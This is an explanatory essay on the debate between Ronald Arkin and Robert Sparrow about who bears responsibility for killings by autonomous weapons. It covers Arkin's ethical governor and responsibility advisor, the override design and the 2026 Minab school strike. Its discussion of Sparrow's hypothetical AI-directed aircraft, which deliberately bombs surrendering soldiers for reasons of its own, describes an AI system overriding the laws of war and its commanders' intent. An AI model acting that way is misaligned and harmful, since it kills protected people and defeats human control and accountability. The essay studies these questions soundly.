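# Ronald Arkin and Robert Sparrow on responsibility and respect in the use of autonomous weapons

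## The two authors and what they mean by autonomy and responsibility

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, disagree about whether armed forces may ethically use autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once they have been given a task. In 2007 Sparrow argued that no one could fairly be held responsible for killings by a truly autonomous weapon, and that using one would therefore be unethical. Arkin replied that people can accept responsibility before a mission starts, and he built prototype software called the responsibility advisor to make them do so explicitly. By 2016 Sparrow relied mainly on a second objection, that killing people with autonomous weapons fails to respect their humanity, however accurate the weapons are.

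Arkin came to the subject from engineering. He had worked on the control of mobile robots for about two decades when the US Army Research Office began to fund his research on the ethics of armed robots. He lists the grant in his curriculum vitae at $290,437, running from July 2006 to June 2009. He set out to explore the thesis that robots might kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, since a robot need not protect itself or act from fear or anger. One product of the grant was the ethical governor, a software component that checks each lethal action the robot's control system proposes against encoded laws of war and rules of engagement (the orders that set out when troops on a given mission may use force). The governor blocks any action that breaks one of these rules.

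Sparrow had written about robot pets and machine intelligence before he turned to weapons. Besides worrying about responsibility, he favours arms control for military robots. He argues that governments may go to war more readily when they can attack from a distance without risking casualties, and that weapons able to fire on their own make accidental war more likely.

### The exchange from 2007 to 2026

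Sparrow began the exchange in *Killer Robots* (2007) by asking whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity that would normally count as a war crime. In the same year, Arkin published a long technical report on how to build the laws of war into a robot's control software, which he developed into his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

In *Building a Better WarBot*, Sparrow (2008) cited Arkin's report repeatedly and thanked Arkin for comments. Their views are closest in this article, published online in December 2008 and in print the following year. Sparrow set aside machines capable of truly autonomous decisions, whose arrival he thought was hard to predict, and asked what the designers of ordinary unmanned systems owe to everyone else. He argued, among other things, that someone should be responsible for each distinct function of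 the system, and that the machine should record its telemetry so that investigators can trace a failure. Arkin also wanted accountability in the design, but they disagreed about how far to trust the machine. Sparrow thought that, barring a remarkable breakthrough, a human would have to stay in the loop before an unmanned system released a lethal weapon.

Arkin and his Georgia Tech colleagues Wagner and Duncan replied to Sparrow by name in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), a technical report they also presented at a workshop on robot ethics in Kobe that May. They agreed with him that responsibility for these weapons must be clear, but denied that making it clear is infeasible.

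A year later, *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (Dabringer 2010), published by the Austrian defence ministry, included separate interviews with both men. Sparrow recalled that Arkin had been "extremely kind" to him when he visited Georgia Tech, but called the project of programming ethics into a weapon "an obvious non-starter". Arkin said that when an autonomous robot does something illegal, a human being is always at fault, whether user, commander, politician, designer, manufacturer or scientist.

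In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin argued for the technology on the grounds that it might save civilians. He called an outright ban premature but supported a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards. He gave the responsibility problem only a few lines, writing that these systems have no moral agency, so the question is the same as for other classes of weapon, and a human must always answer for their use.

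*Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016), published three years later, is Sparrow's longest treatment of Arkin. It works through two rounds of argument between Arkin and his critics before turning to the respect argument.

The two seem not to have debated in public after that. Arkin's curriculum vitae lists debates on autonomous weapons at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in 2014 and at an artificial intelligence conference in Austin in 2015, but neither entry names Sparrow. Both men have continued to work on the subject separately. Sparrow returned to the 2016 article in an essay, *Robots and Respect Revisited: From Autonomous Weapon Systems to Autonomous Military Operations*. Arkin gave a talk in Osaka in July 2025 with a title about whether reductions in noncombatant casualties are achievable. In April 2026, he and Alan Wagner, his co-author on the 2009 reply, presented a framework for benchmarking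 the decisions of lethal autonomous weapons.

### Two senses of autonomy

Arkin and Sparrow use the word "autonomy" differently, and Arkin has said so. In a footnote to his 2013 essay, he adopts a roboticist's definition, the ability "to designate and engage a target without additional human intervention" once someone has given the machine its task. He distinguishes this from the philosopher's sense of "possessing free will and moral agency". A machine can be autonomous in the roboticist's sense without wanting anything or understanding what it is doing.

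Sparrow's 2007 argument uses the philosophical sense of autonomy. For Sparrow, an autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its own ends, and a fully autonomous agent has in some sense chosen those ends by reasoning from its own experience. Such a machine would act for reasons that depend on internal states that work like human beliefs, desires and values, and it could revise those states as it learned. Its behaviour would be hard to predict but not random. Sparrow then ties autonomy to responsibility by definition, so that when an agent acts autonomously, no one else is responsible for what it does.

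Sparrow knows that engineers and soldiers often mean much less by "autonomous" than he does. The military commonly calls a "fire and forget" missile autonomous because it can pursue its target after launch, and Sparrow grants that such weapons raise no ethical questions that other long-range weapons don't also raise.

Autonomy is therefore a scale that runs from things with little or none of their own to full moral agents. Sparrow thinks that sophisticated thinking machines would probably sit in a "grey area" in the middle, too independent for their actions to be attributed to the people who set them going, but not something anyone could sensibly blame. Four cases along this scale show how something can be autonomous in one sense but not the other.

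Arkin and colleagues count land mines among the weapons that already use lethal force autonomously "to some degree", because nobody intervenes between when a mine is laid and when it explodes. In the philosopher's sense, a mine has no autonomy. Sparrow said in his interview with Dabringer that there may be a sense in which the mine "chose" to explode at a particular moment, but the responsibility rests with whoever laid it, ordered it laid or designed it.

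Only some cruise missiles meet the definition of autonomy in Arkin's footnote. The simplest kind flies to a target that a person has picked, so it engages a target without designating one. Sparrow cites Boeing's SLAM-ER, which has a target recognition system that lets it select a target once it reaches its area of operations, and a planned US Air Force munition that would search 33 square miles and set its own warhead to suit what it found. Both easily meet Arkin's definition, but they are still near the bottom of Sparrow's scale because their ends are entirely those of the people who built and launched them.

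If a weapon keeps learning in use, its decisions may come to reflect its experience and surroundings as much as its original programming, or more. That would put it in the grey area, but learning alone would not make it responsible for what it does. Sparrow thinks a responsible machine would have to be a fit subject of punishment, and he doubts that any machine ever will be.

Human soldiers are autonomous in both senses. They find targets for themselves once given a task, and they have ends of their own, for which others can praise or punish them. If troops disobey orders even though their commander took all feasible steps to prevent it, the moral responsibility passes down to the troops. With a machine in the grey area, as Sparrow told Dabringer, there is nobody below the commander to bear that responsibility.

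Sparrow's 2010 interview suggests that he would class Arkin's robots with landmines. He says there that the landmine remains the right model even for a robot with a very sophisticated onboard computer that tracks and attacks various targets, as long as the robot plainly lacks consciousness and volition. He adds that no military robot then in existence came anywhere near the further stage he had in mind in *Killer Robots*. Arkin says outright that his machines lack moral agency, so the two do not contradict each other on this point, and a good part of Sparrow's 2007 argument concerns a machine that Arkin was not proposing to build. In the 2016 article, however, Sparrow writes of robots that identify targets and destroy them "without the direct oversight of a human operator", which is very close to Arkin's own usage.

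### *Jus in bello* and the principle of distinction

Both men argue within just war theory, the tradition of thought about when a war is just and how to fight it justly. *Jus ad bellum* is the part about going to war. *Jus in bello* governs conduct during a war, including whom a force may attack and how, and it applies to every side, whether or not its cause is just.

International humanitarian law includes the principle of distinction, which Arkin and Sparrow usually call discrimination. It allows attacks on combatants and military objects but never on civilians. Another rule, proportionality, limits the force used and the incidental harm to civilians to what the military aim can justify. Enemy soldiers who have surrendered, or whose wounds have taken them out of the fight, are no longer legitimate targets, and much of the difficulty for a machine lies in recognising such cases. In his interview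 with Dabringer, Sparrow gives the example of an enemy battle tank. One would normally think it acceptable to attack the tank, but it may not be if the crew has surrendered, if the tank is too badly damaged to threaten anyone, or if it has just started towing a bus full of schoolchildren. Arkin accepts that recognising people who are out of the fight is one of the "profound technological challenges", but he expects engineers to meet it eventually in narrow and well-understood situations.

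Responsibility matters because a rule against attacking civilians has to bind somebody. Sparrow says that one can treat the demand for a responsible person as a requirement of *jus in bello* or as a precondition of applying it. Either way, in his view, no army may use a weapon that typically leaves no one to answer for its victims. Arkin and colleagues do not contest the demand, and they quote the just war theorist Michael Walzer to the same effect: "If there are recognizable war crimes, there must be recognizable criminals".

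Arkin and Sparrow disagree about anti-personnel mines. Arkin and colleagues say people condemn these mines because the mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and that attributing responsibility has nothing to do with it. Sparrow accepts the usual objection but also puts it another way, saying that when an army uses such mines, no one takes responsibility for deciding who is killed and who is not. He later remarks that responsibility for a mine's victims rests with the person who laid it. These claims are consistent if the soldier is responsible for laying the mine even though nobody decided which particular passer-by it would kill.

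### Kinds of responsibility

A machine that causes a death is causally responsible for it, as a loose roof tile would be, but neither Arkin nor Sparrow thinks this is enough. Sparrow takes moral responsibility to mean being the proper object of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment. Legal responsibility is liability before a court or a military tribunal. Sparrow says that his argument concerns both moral and legal responsibility, but a person can have one without the other. In the interview with Dabringer, he predicts that armed forces will eventually settle on a rule of strict liability, under which the commander who orders the use of an autonomous weapon is liable for any deaths that result. There would then always be someone to prosecute, but officers could be convicted for things they could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented, so Sparrow doubts that the rule would be fair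 to them.

The distinction between accepting responsibility beforehand and deserving blame afterwards cuts across these and bears more directly on the dispute with Arkin. A person accepts responsibility at a particular time, by making a commitment. Whether they deserve blame later depends on what they knew, what they could have foreseen and how much control they had, and no commitment can settle those facts in advance. If an officer signs for a mission and the weapon then does something nobody could have predicted, the officer has accepted responsibility but is not necessarily at fault.

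Sparrow at one point conflates accepting responsibility with being responsible, when he writes that respect for the enemy requires that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible" for the decision to kill. Arkin's advisor gets a person to accept responsibility, whereas most of Sparrow's 2007 argument is about whether anyone would deserve blame. Arkin and colleagues seem aware of the difference. They say that a deliberate assumption of responsibility can "at least help focus" the later assignment of it, and that it would be naïve to expect their software to solve every problem of this kind.

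### The responsibility gap

The usual name for the underlying difficulty, the "responsibility gap", comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who wrote in 2004 about machines that learn. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes a harm that someone should answer for, but it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. As Arkin and colleagues report Matthias's argument, it is reasonable to hold people to account for a machine that works from explicit facts and rules, because they can inspect what it has stored and correct it if necessary. Once the machine's behaviour comes from a learning algorithm, the operator can no longer predict, even in principle, what it will do. Society must then either blame people for the actions of machines over which they lacked sufficient control, which Matthias calls an injustice, or find a new way to deal with the gap in its moral practice and legislation.

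Arkin responds by avoiding the kind of design that creates the responsibility gap. He and his colleagues do not advocate uninspectable machine learning for any component that governs the robot's ethical conduct. The one component that adapts does so by changing explicit rules, and it is not allowed to change them during a mission.

This is a more direct answer to Matthias than to Sparrow. Matthias's gap arises when people can't predict or control the machine, so a designer who restores both prediction and control closes it. Sparrow thinks autonomy involves more than unpredictability. An officer who orders a shot is still responsible if the shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow is troubled by a machine that really makes the choice itself, which he thinks could be a problem even if the machine usually chose the right target.

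## Sparrow's argument that no one can fairly be held responsible

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow combines a claim about what a just war requires with a search for someone who could be held responsible for what a machine does. He does not number his steps, but they are roughly as follows.

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. Once a weapon is autonomous enough, it is unfair to hold the people who designed or programmed it responsible for what it does.
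3. It is also unfair to hold the commanding officer who ordered its use responsible.
4. Nobody can hold the machine itself responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. It is therefore unethical to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow does not state the fifth step. The conclusion would apply even to a weapon that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, so a critic cannot answer the argument just by pointing to the weapon's accuracy and would have to show that one of the premises is false.

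### The surrendering column

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled that they want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The machine had reasons, though bad ones. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden, or it wanted to frighten other enemy troops or avenge robots destroyed in battle. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

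Sparrow thinks the programmers would deserve blame if they had been negligent, but he gives two reasons why they might not have been. They may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

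Sparrow's own footnote makes the programmers look less innocent. He writes that the machine's "reasons" may be an observer's interpretation of a calculation that weighs battlefield factors, and that programmers might well give a weapon objectives such as preserving friendly forces or attacking enemy morale. But a team that gave a bomber the objective of damaging morale, with no effective bar on killing people who had surrendered, would seem to have been negligent. For the case to support his argument, the programmers must have taken every reasonable precaution and the machine must have bombed the column anyway.

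Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow concedes that this is good enough for existing weapons, and for any weapon that is autonomous only in the sense that its behaviour is hard to predict. But he finds it strange to define a "smart" weapon by its unpredictability, since armies buy such weapons expecting them to hit the right targets more reliably. In his view, the weapon is different because it chooses its targets, so the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, further complicates the officer's position by imagining that the officer sent the machine out only for reconnaissance, and that it came under fire and shot back, which led the enemy troops to try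 to surrender.

Sparrow admits that he cannot say exactly what it means for the machine to have been able to do otherwise, and that this "must remain somewhat mysterious". But the third premise depends on the machine having had that ability, because if its "choice" is only the output of a complicated process that somebody decided to start, the artillery comparison still holds.

### Whether every death needs someone to answer for it

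Sparrow gives several reasons for the first premise. One is respect for the enemy, which he developed into a separate argument in 2016. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin". The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and why they acted. Finally, the laws of war have to apply to someone. If courts could not identify those responsible for war crimes, they could not prosecute them, and Sparrow expects this would have disastrous effects on how armies fight.

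Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes no one is to blame for a death, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave no one to blame.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think that a weapon can be permissible even if it will predictably cause some deaths for which nobody is to blame. They start with the example of a bridge, which engineers build to a required standard of reliability, called its tolerance level. Whoever sets the standard has to weigh the cost of a stronger bridge against the harm if it collapses. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a bridge that met a reasonable standard, people may die without anyone being at fault.

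For a weapon, the tolerance level would include how reliably it attacks only combatants. Public authorities would be to blame for deaths caused by their failure to regulate, engineers for deaths caused by failing to build to the standard, and commanders for deaths caused by using the weapon outside its limits. A weapon that met the standard might still attack, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and no one would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Simpson and Müller separate blame from responsibility. A company that sells a malaria drug with a rare and serious side effect may owe compensation to the people it harms, even if it was right to sell the drug.

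Civilians in the enemy's country, however, have not agreed to bear this risk, and the army using the robots has taken its own soldiers out of danger. Simpson and Müller therefore argue that the weapon is permissible only if it meets two conditions. Civilians must face a lower risk of unjust death from a force that includes robots than from an all-human force, and the risk from the force with robots must also be as low as the technology allows.

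Simpson and Müller use an example to show why the total number of deaths is not enough to judge a policy. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, which gives 40 expected deaths. One policy cuts expected deaths to 11 but raises the risk for a million of those people fivefold, to 1 in 100,000. Another removes the risk for half the population and halves it for everyone else, which leaves ten expected deaths. The first policy sacrifices some people for others, while the second makes everyone safer, though unequally. Simpson and Müller say that robots meeting their conditions would be like the second policy.

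This is a good answer for malfunctions. It also fits what Sparrow says about accidents, since commanders would still be responsible for the great majority of killings, which went as planned. But Sparrow stipulates that the bombing of the column was not a malfunction. Cogley objects that the same reasoning would excuse human soldiers. If an army trained a battalion so well that it met both conditions, and one of its soldiers then committed a war crime, we would still want to know whether that soldier deserved punishment. Cogley is right about the soldier, but the example works because soldiers are responsible agents, so we can't use it to decide whom to blame when the thing that killed people is not one.

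### What commanders already answer for

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman disputes the third premise by looking at how armies already assign responsibility. Soldiers do not fight entirely for their own purposes, so their commanders always share responsibility for what they do. Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who took part in the rape and murder of an Iraqi girl and killed her family. Green had told a psychiatrist, the brigade chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. His guilt did not excuse the superiors who left him in a position to commit these crimes.

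Military law contains the same idea. Under the Yamashita standard, named after a Japanese general whose troops committed atrocities in the Philippines, commanders answer for what they should have known as well as what they knew. Schieman applies this standard to machines through the example of the Captor, a US Navy mine that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. The mine could not judge whether an attack was justified, so commanders had to control where, when and how they used it. A commander who gives a more sophisticated weapon a task beyond its abilities would likewise be to blame.

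Command responsibility deals with many of the cases that worry Sparrow, but not all of them. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Schieman quotes, makes superiors liable if they knew of a breach, or had information that should have led them to expect it, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. An officer who tested the bomber thoroughly, restricted its mission sensibly and had no warning would not be liable under this rule. In Green's case there was also a murderer to convict, but if a machine does the killing, the commander's negligence may be the only fault anyone can find, and sometimes the commander will not have been negligent.

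Schieman answers the complaint that this burden is unfair to commanders with "so much the worse for fairness", which comes close to accepting the choice Sparrow offers. Sparrow agrees that an army could insist on the officer's responsibility, but only by sometimes punishing officers for things they could not control. He concludes that these weapons are unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who will have to answer for them. In his 2010 interview, *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, he says that armies that use such weapons must impose strict liability on a human being. His disagreement with Schieman is therefore largely about whether this unfairness is a reason to reject the weapons or a normal burden of command. Arkin's proposal that officers accept responsibility in advance is a way of making that burden fairer.

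### Child soldiers and the space between tool and agent

Sparrow uses child soldiers to illustrate the cases between tools and full moral agents. Children make decisions, and they are far more autonomous than any robot that existed in 2007. But young children do not fully understand the moral significance of killing, or the connection between a crime and its punishment, so it would be wrong to punish them as adults. Their commanders do not really control them either. Sparrow does not think the problem is that children are unreliable, since sending a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height.

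Simpson and Müller think the example supports the opposite conclusion. For decades the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, abducted children and made them fight, and Simpson and Müller say there is no doubt that its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the children's killings. It is negligent to give someone a dangerous tool before they are competent to use it, just as it is to let a learner drive alone. They accept that a responsibility gap can occur elsewhere. In 1993, two ten-year-olds in Britain murdered the toddler James Bulger. Nobody had armed the boys and sent them out to fight, and if their parents could not have foreseen the murder, perhaps no one was fully responsible.

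In his interview six years earlier, Sparrow had instead said that even the person who conscripts children seems to be responsible for conscripting them "rather than for what the children do in battle". This is hard to believe of Kony, who intended the killings. But Simpson and Müller's principle depends on negligence, and it is not obviously negligent to use a machine that has proved more careful than human soldiers. If such a machine bombed the surrendering column, Simpson and Müller would have to rely on their risk test and say that the risk was permissible and the deaths were nobody's fault. Sparrow's first premise rules out that answer for any weapon that typically leaves no one to blame, so his argument against a very reliable machine depends on that premise.

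Michael Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, denies that a machine could be in this grey area. He says that an autonomous weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or isn't. If it isn't, its decisions are those of the people who built and deployed it, and they are to blame to the extent that they should have foreseen the harm and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen it, the death was an accident like any other equipment failure. If the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and it may also have rights, which would make it wrong to reprogram it or send it to fight our wars. He thinks Sparrow treats the machine as making real decisions in order to excuse the humans, then denies that it is responsible for them.

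There is a tension in describing a machine that might take revenge but cannot be guilty of anything. Still, Robillard's choice is too strict as a general principle, because a ten-year-old makes real decisions without being fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller, who also reject Sparrow's conclusion, find this kind of gap "very plausible". Robillard's argument is stronger as a claim about the machines armies are likely to build. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) similarly treats these machines as carrying out targeting decisions that human programmers have made. Wood (2025) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can keep both control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will.

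Sparrow can accept most of this, since he already treats robots without consciousness or volition like landmines. But the more machines fit that description, the fewer weapons his argument rules out.

### Punishing a machine

The fourth premise depends on Sparrow's view that nobody can be morally responsible unless it makes sense to punish them. He considers how an intelligent machine's owners might punish it, such as by docking its wages, restricting its movements, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. None of this would be punishment, he argues, unless the machine suffered in a way that people took seriously. If they later learned that the machine was innocent, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it.

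Sparrow thinks that a machine that met this condition would defeat armies' purpose in using robots, which is to reduce soldiers' deaths. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

Zając, in *Punishing Robots*, accepts Sparrow's argument about programmers and commanders but argues that most of the aims of punishment do not require suffering. A robot's owners can incapacitate it by switching it off and rehabilitate it by retraining it. They can also deter it, provided it pursues goals and avoids whatever would frustrate them. Zając imagines ordering a robot to clear a house of armed opponents and warning it that killing any unarmed person carries a 90 per cent chance that its mission will count as a failure. The robot would then avoid killing unarmed people unless it expected that sparing them would give it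 an even lower chance of success. Only retribution is lost, and Zając thinks it matters less than the lives these weapons might save. States have often given up retribution for a similar reason, granting war criminals immunity in exchange for peace.

The commander in the example can influence the robot, but this does not make the robot answerable for anything. If such orders worked reliably, the commander would have the control that Sparrow says is missing, and the robot would look more like a tool. If they failed, someone would still have to explain the failure to the relatives of the dead. Zając also notes that a robot with a fixed allowance of civilian deaths might use it up carelessly near the end of a mission, and concludes that human supervision is always desirable where possible.

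Cogley goes further and argues that a robot could deserve blame. The future robots he imagines would not feel pain but would have "machine guilt", a state that represents an action as wrong, registers how serious it was and changes how the robot values such actions in future. To blame someone is to tell them that they have done wrong and ask them to acknowledge it. Cogley thinks that a robot able to recognise its mistake, tell people so and change its behaviour could do what the person blaming it asks, and so could deserve blame. He concedes that punishment may by definition require harm, and uses "punishment*" for doing the same things to a robot that can't be harmed in the ordinary way. If good effects justify punishing humans, they could justify punishment* too. Cogley considers it a problem with human punishment if people punish because they enjoy seeing wrongdoers suffer.

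This is a serious challenge to Sparrow's link between responsibility and suffering, since an agent that understood and acknowledged a wrong would not obviously escape blame just because it felt no pain. But machine guilt may not amount to understanding. Cogley describes it as an error-correction mechanism, and a system can correct an error without grasping why the error was wrong. Cogley calls such robots "a long way from being developed", and until they exist, armies cannot use his argument to blame anyone for what their weapons do.

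### When a human has the last word

Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects military pressure to erode this requirement, because battles will become too fast for human decisions and enemies will attack the communication links. He also claims that a version of the problem survives even with a human in charge. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets radar and other data and displays each nearby object as an icon, showing whether it is probably friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible for firing if the icon is wrong.

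The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 seems close to this case. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, while a UN mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime. In *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, DeCamp (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report of their internal inquiry until after the November elections. The US government had not admitted carrying out the strike by then. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from officials and other sources speaking to the press.

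According to The New York Times (2026), people briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings said that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The school had once been part of a military base but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), drawing on US press accounts, reported in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* that an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

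Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. The same Chinese report says that some staff relied on it too heavily and had expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

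Maven's role is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision, but that is his opinion and not a finding of the inquiry. Who approved the target and what that person saw have not been made public.

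If these reports are right, the false information about Minab came from human records and people could have caught it at several points, so this was not a machine making a choice for which no human can answer. Robillard's advice to examine the people and organisations around the weapon fits the case well. So does Sparrow's earlier recommendation that someone be responsible for each distinct function of an unmanned system. Some staff apparently assumed that Maven was checking the age of the intelligence, while Palantir says this was never Maven's function.

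The Pentagon has not released the facts needed to tell whether the officer who approved the strike is in the same position as Sparrow's pilot. If the warnings reached that officer, the officer can be blamed under the standard of what a commander should have known. If they did not, and the officer had no reason to doubt the target, much of the blame belongs to whoever ignored the warnings or let the database go out of date. In either case, the relatives have not received the answer Sparrow says they are owed, though so far this is because the government has withheld it.

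Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes may catch the next outdated record. But if the software wrongly confirms a target and the officer cannot check it independently, the officer's position will be much closer to the pilot's than any position reported so far in the Minab case.

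## Arkin's responsibility advisor and his replies on responsibility

In their 2009 report, Arkin and colleagues make three replies to Sparrow's claim that no one can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. They then describe the responsibility advisor, the software that their third reply depends on.

Arkin's replies begin with weapons that armies already use. Land mines, cruise missiles and the Phalanx, a gun that finds and shoots down missiles approaching a ship, all apply lethal force with some autonomy, and apart from anti-personnel mines they are not generally considered unethical. This does little to weaken Sparrow's argument, which concerns weapons with more autonomy than these.

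Next, they say that Sparrow overlooks the possibility of building ethical rules into the robot. Such rules might make war crimes rarer, but Sparrow had already allowed that robots might learn to tell a war crime from a legitimate attack, and he was asking who is responsible for the crimes that still occur. The rules help answer that question if all of the robot's "beliefs" are written down. Under the standard that Arkin and colleagues take from the Nuremberg trials, a soldier who pleads superior orders must have believed that the act was permissible and the only morally reasonable one available. Investigators can read the robot's "beliefs" to check both conditions. If it meets them, the robot is excused, and responsibility returns to the people who designed, deployed and commanded it, because they controlled what it believed.

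Their third reply is that the problem is solvable if people explicitly accept responsibility at every step of a weapon's deployment. By 2013 Arkin was treating the matter as nearly settled. He held that a human must always answer for a robot's use, and for this view he referred readers to "The Robot Didn't Do It", a position paper he had written for a workshop in Charlottesville that January. The workshop's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* similarly call the worry about machines for which nobody can be responsible a distraction, and urge developers to divide tasks between people and machines so that people can be responsible.

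But Sparrow also thought the robot could not be blamed. If the robot is not responsible, it doesn't follow that somebody else is.

Answering Sparrow was only one reason for building the advisor. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), his final report to the Army, Arkin lists as one of the project's aims that accountability be "engineered into these systems from the onset". He had already recommended a way of advising operators about their responsibility in his 2007 technical report.

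The same project surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public, and the results did not fit either man's view neatly. Respondents blamed robots less than any other party for lethal errors, but 40 per cent still held an autonomous robot responsible to a significant or very significant extent. They also blamed a robot's designer 31 per cent less when a soldier controlled the robot than when it was autonomous. Respondents blamed the machine and its maker more when the soldier had less control, whereas the advisor still asks the operator to accept responsibility.

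### Accepting responsibility before a mission

Arkin's robots may use lethal force only when a rule requires it. Forbidding constraints, which come mainly from the laws of war, prohibit attacks. Obligating constraints, which come from the mission's rules of engagement, require them. If no obligating constraint applies, the robot does not fire, even if the attack would be lawful. Arkin and colleagues chose this stricter standard partly because it makes responsibility easier to assign, since people have to write down and accept every ground on which the robot may kill.

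Their design deals with responsibility at four levels:

1. A person authorises the system for a particular mission.
2. Anyone who overrides the ethical controls accepts responsibility for doing so.
3. The people who write the rules of engagement, and those who translate them into a form the machine can use, answer for that work.
4. The system verifies that only military personnel are in charge, since civilian operators have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations.

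The Georgia Tech group built part of this into MissionLab, its software for planning robot missions. The prototype takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. A server standing in for the military's information network checks these details.
2. The operator picks a mission from a library of missions that a commander has already approved.
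3. The software presents the mission's obligations one at a time in plain text, each followed by case studies from the news. The operator must accept each one to continue.
4. The software presents any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the conduct of the mission.

The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the ethical governor, which enforces them during the mission.

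The operator reviews every obligation but only the new prohibitions, because training is supposed to cover the older ones. The design also calls for explanations of why an attack is militarily necessary, how the robot will identify combatants, and how it will keep its response proportionate. The operator should see what expert ethicists thought of similar past missions. In the prototype, though, acceptance mostly means clicking a box marked "next", which an operator can do without reading much, as when installing software.

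### Overriding the governor

In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. Arkin and colleagues turned the episode into a test scenario, in which a robot carrying suitable weapons has correctly identified enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. Before the mission, the advisor informs the operator that the robot must fire on targets of this kind but must not fire on targets near cultural property. Both rules apply in the cemetery, and the prohibition overrides the obligation, so the governor sets the permission-to-fire variable to false.

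The operator can reverse that setting, but not alone. The software lists each prohibition that the attack would break, with the reasons, and the operator must check them off one by one. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must separately send a coded authorisation. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. A single operator can, however, stop an attack instantly from the console.

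The table below applies the report's four combinations to this scenario. The last two rows cover a variation in which the fighters have left the cemetery for open ground where the mission's rules require the robot to attack them.

| Governor's setting | Operator overrides? | Result | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire | The fighters are in the cemetery and the robot leaves them alone |
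| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire | Two people authorise an attack on the cemetery |
| Fire | No | Can fire | The robot attacks the fighters on open ground |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire | The operator notices something wrong and stops the attack |

The weapon can fire when exactly one of the two inputs is true (an "exclusive or"), which creates a hazard. Suppose the operator uses the override to stop an attack on open ground, as in the fourth row, and the fighters then walk back into the cemetery. The governor changes its setting to "do not fire". If the override is still on, the weapon can now fire, as in the second row. The two-person rule should prevent this, but only if the software applies it whenever the governor's setting changes, as well as when someone presses the button.

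The override is based on Walzer's view that a leader facing an imminent catastrophe may have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt. Arkin and colleagues insist that only humans may make that decision. Once they do, the robot counts as an extension of the soldier, and the people who ordered the override are fully responsible. The report adds that it may be wise to leave the override out, so that the system can err only by not firing.

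Responsibility is clearest in the second row, where two named people have read the rules they are breaking. Sparrow's problem arises in the third row, where the robot fires without anyone intervening and the operator's last decision may have been to type a name hours earlier.

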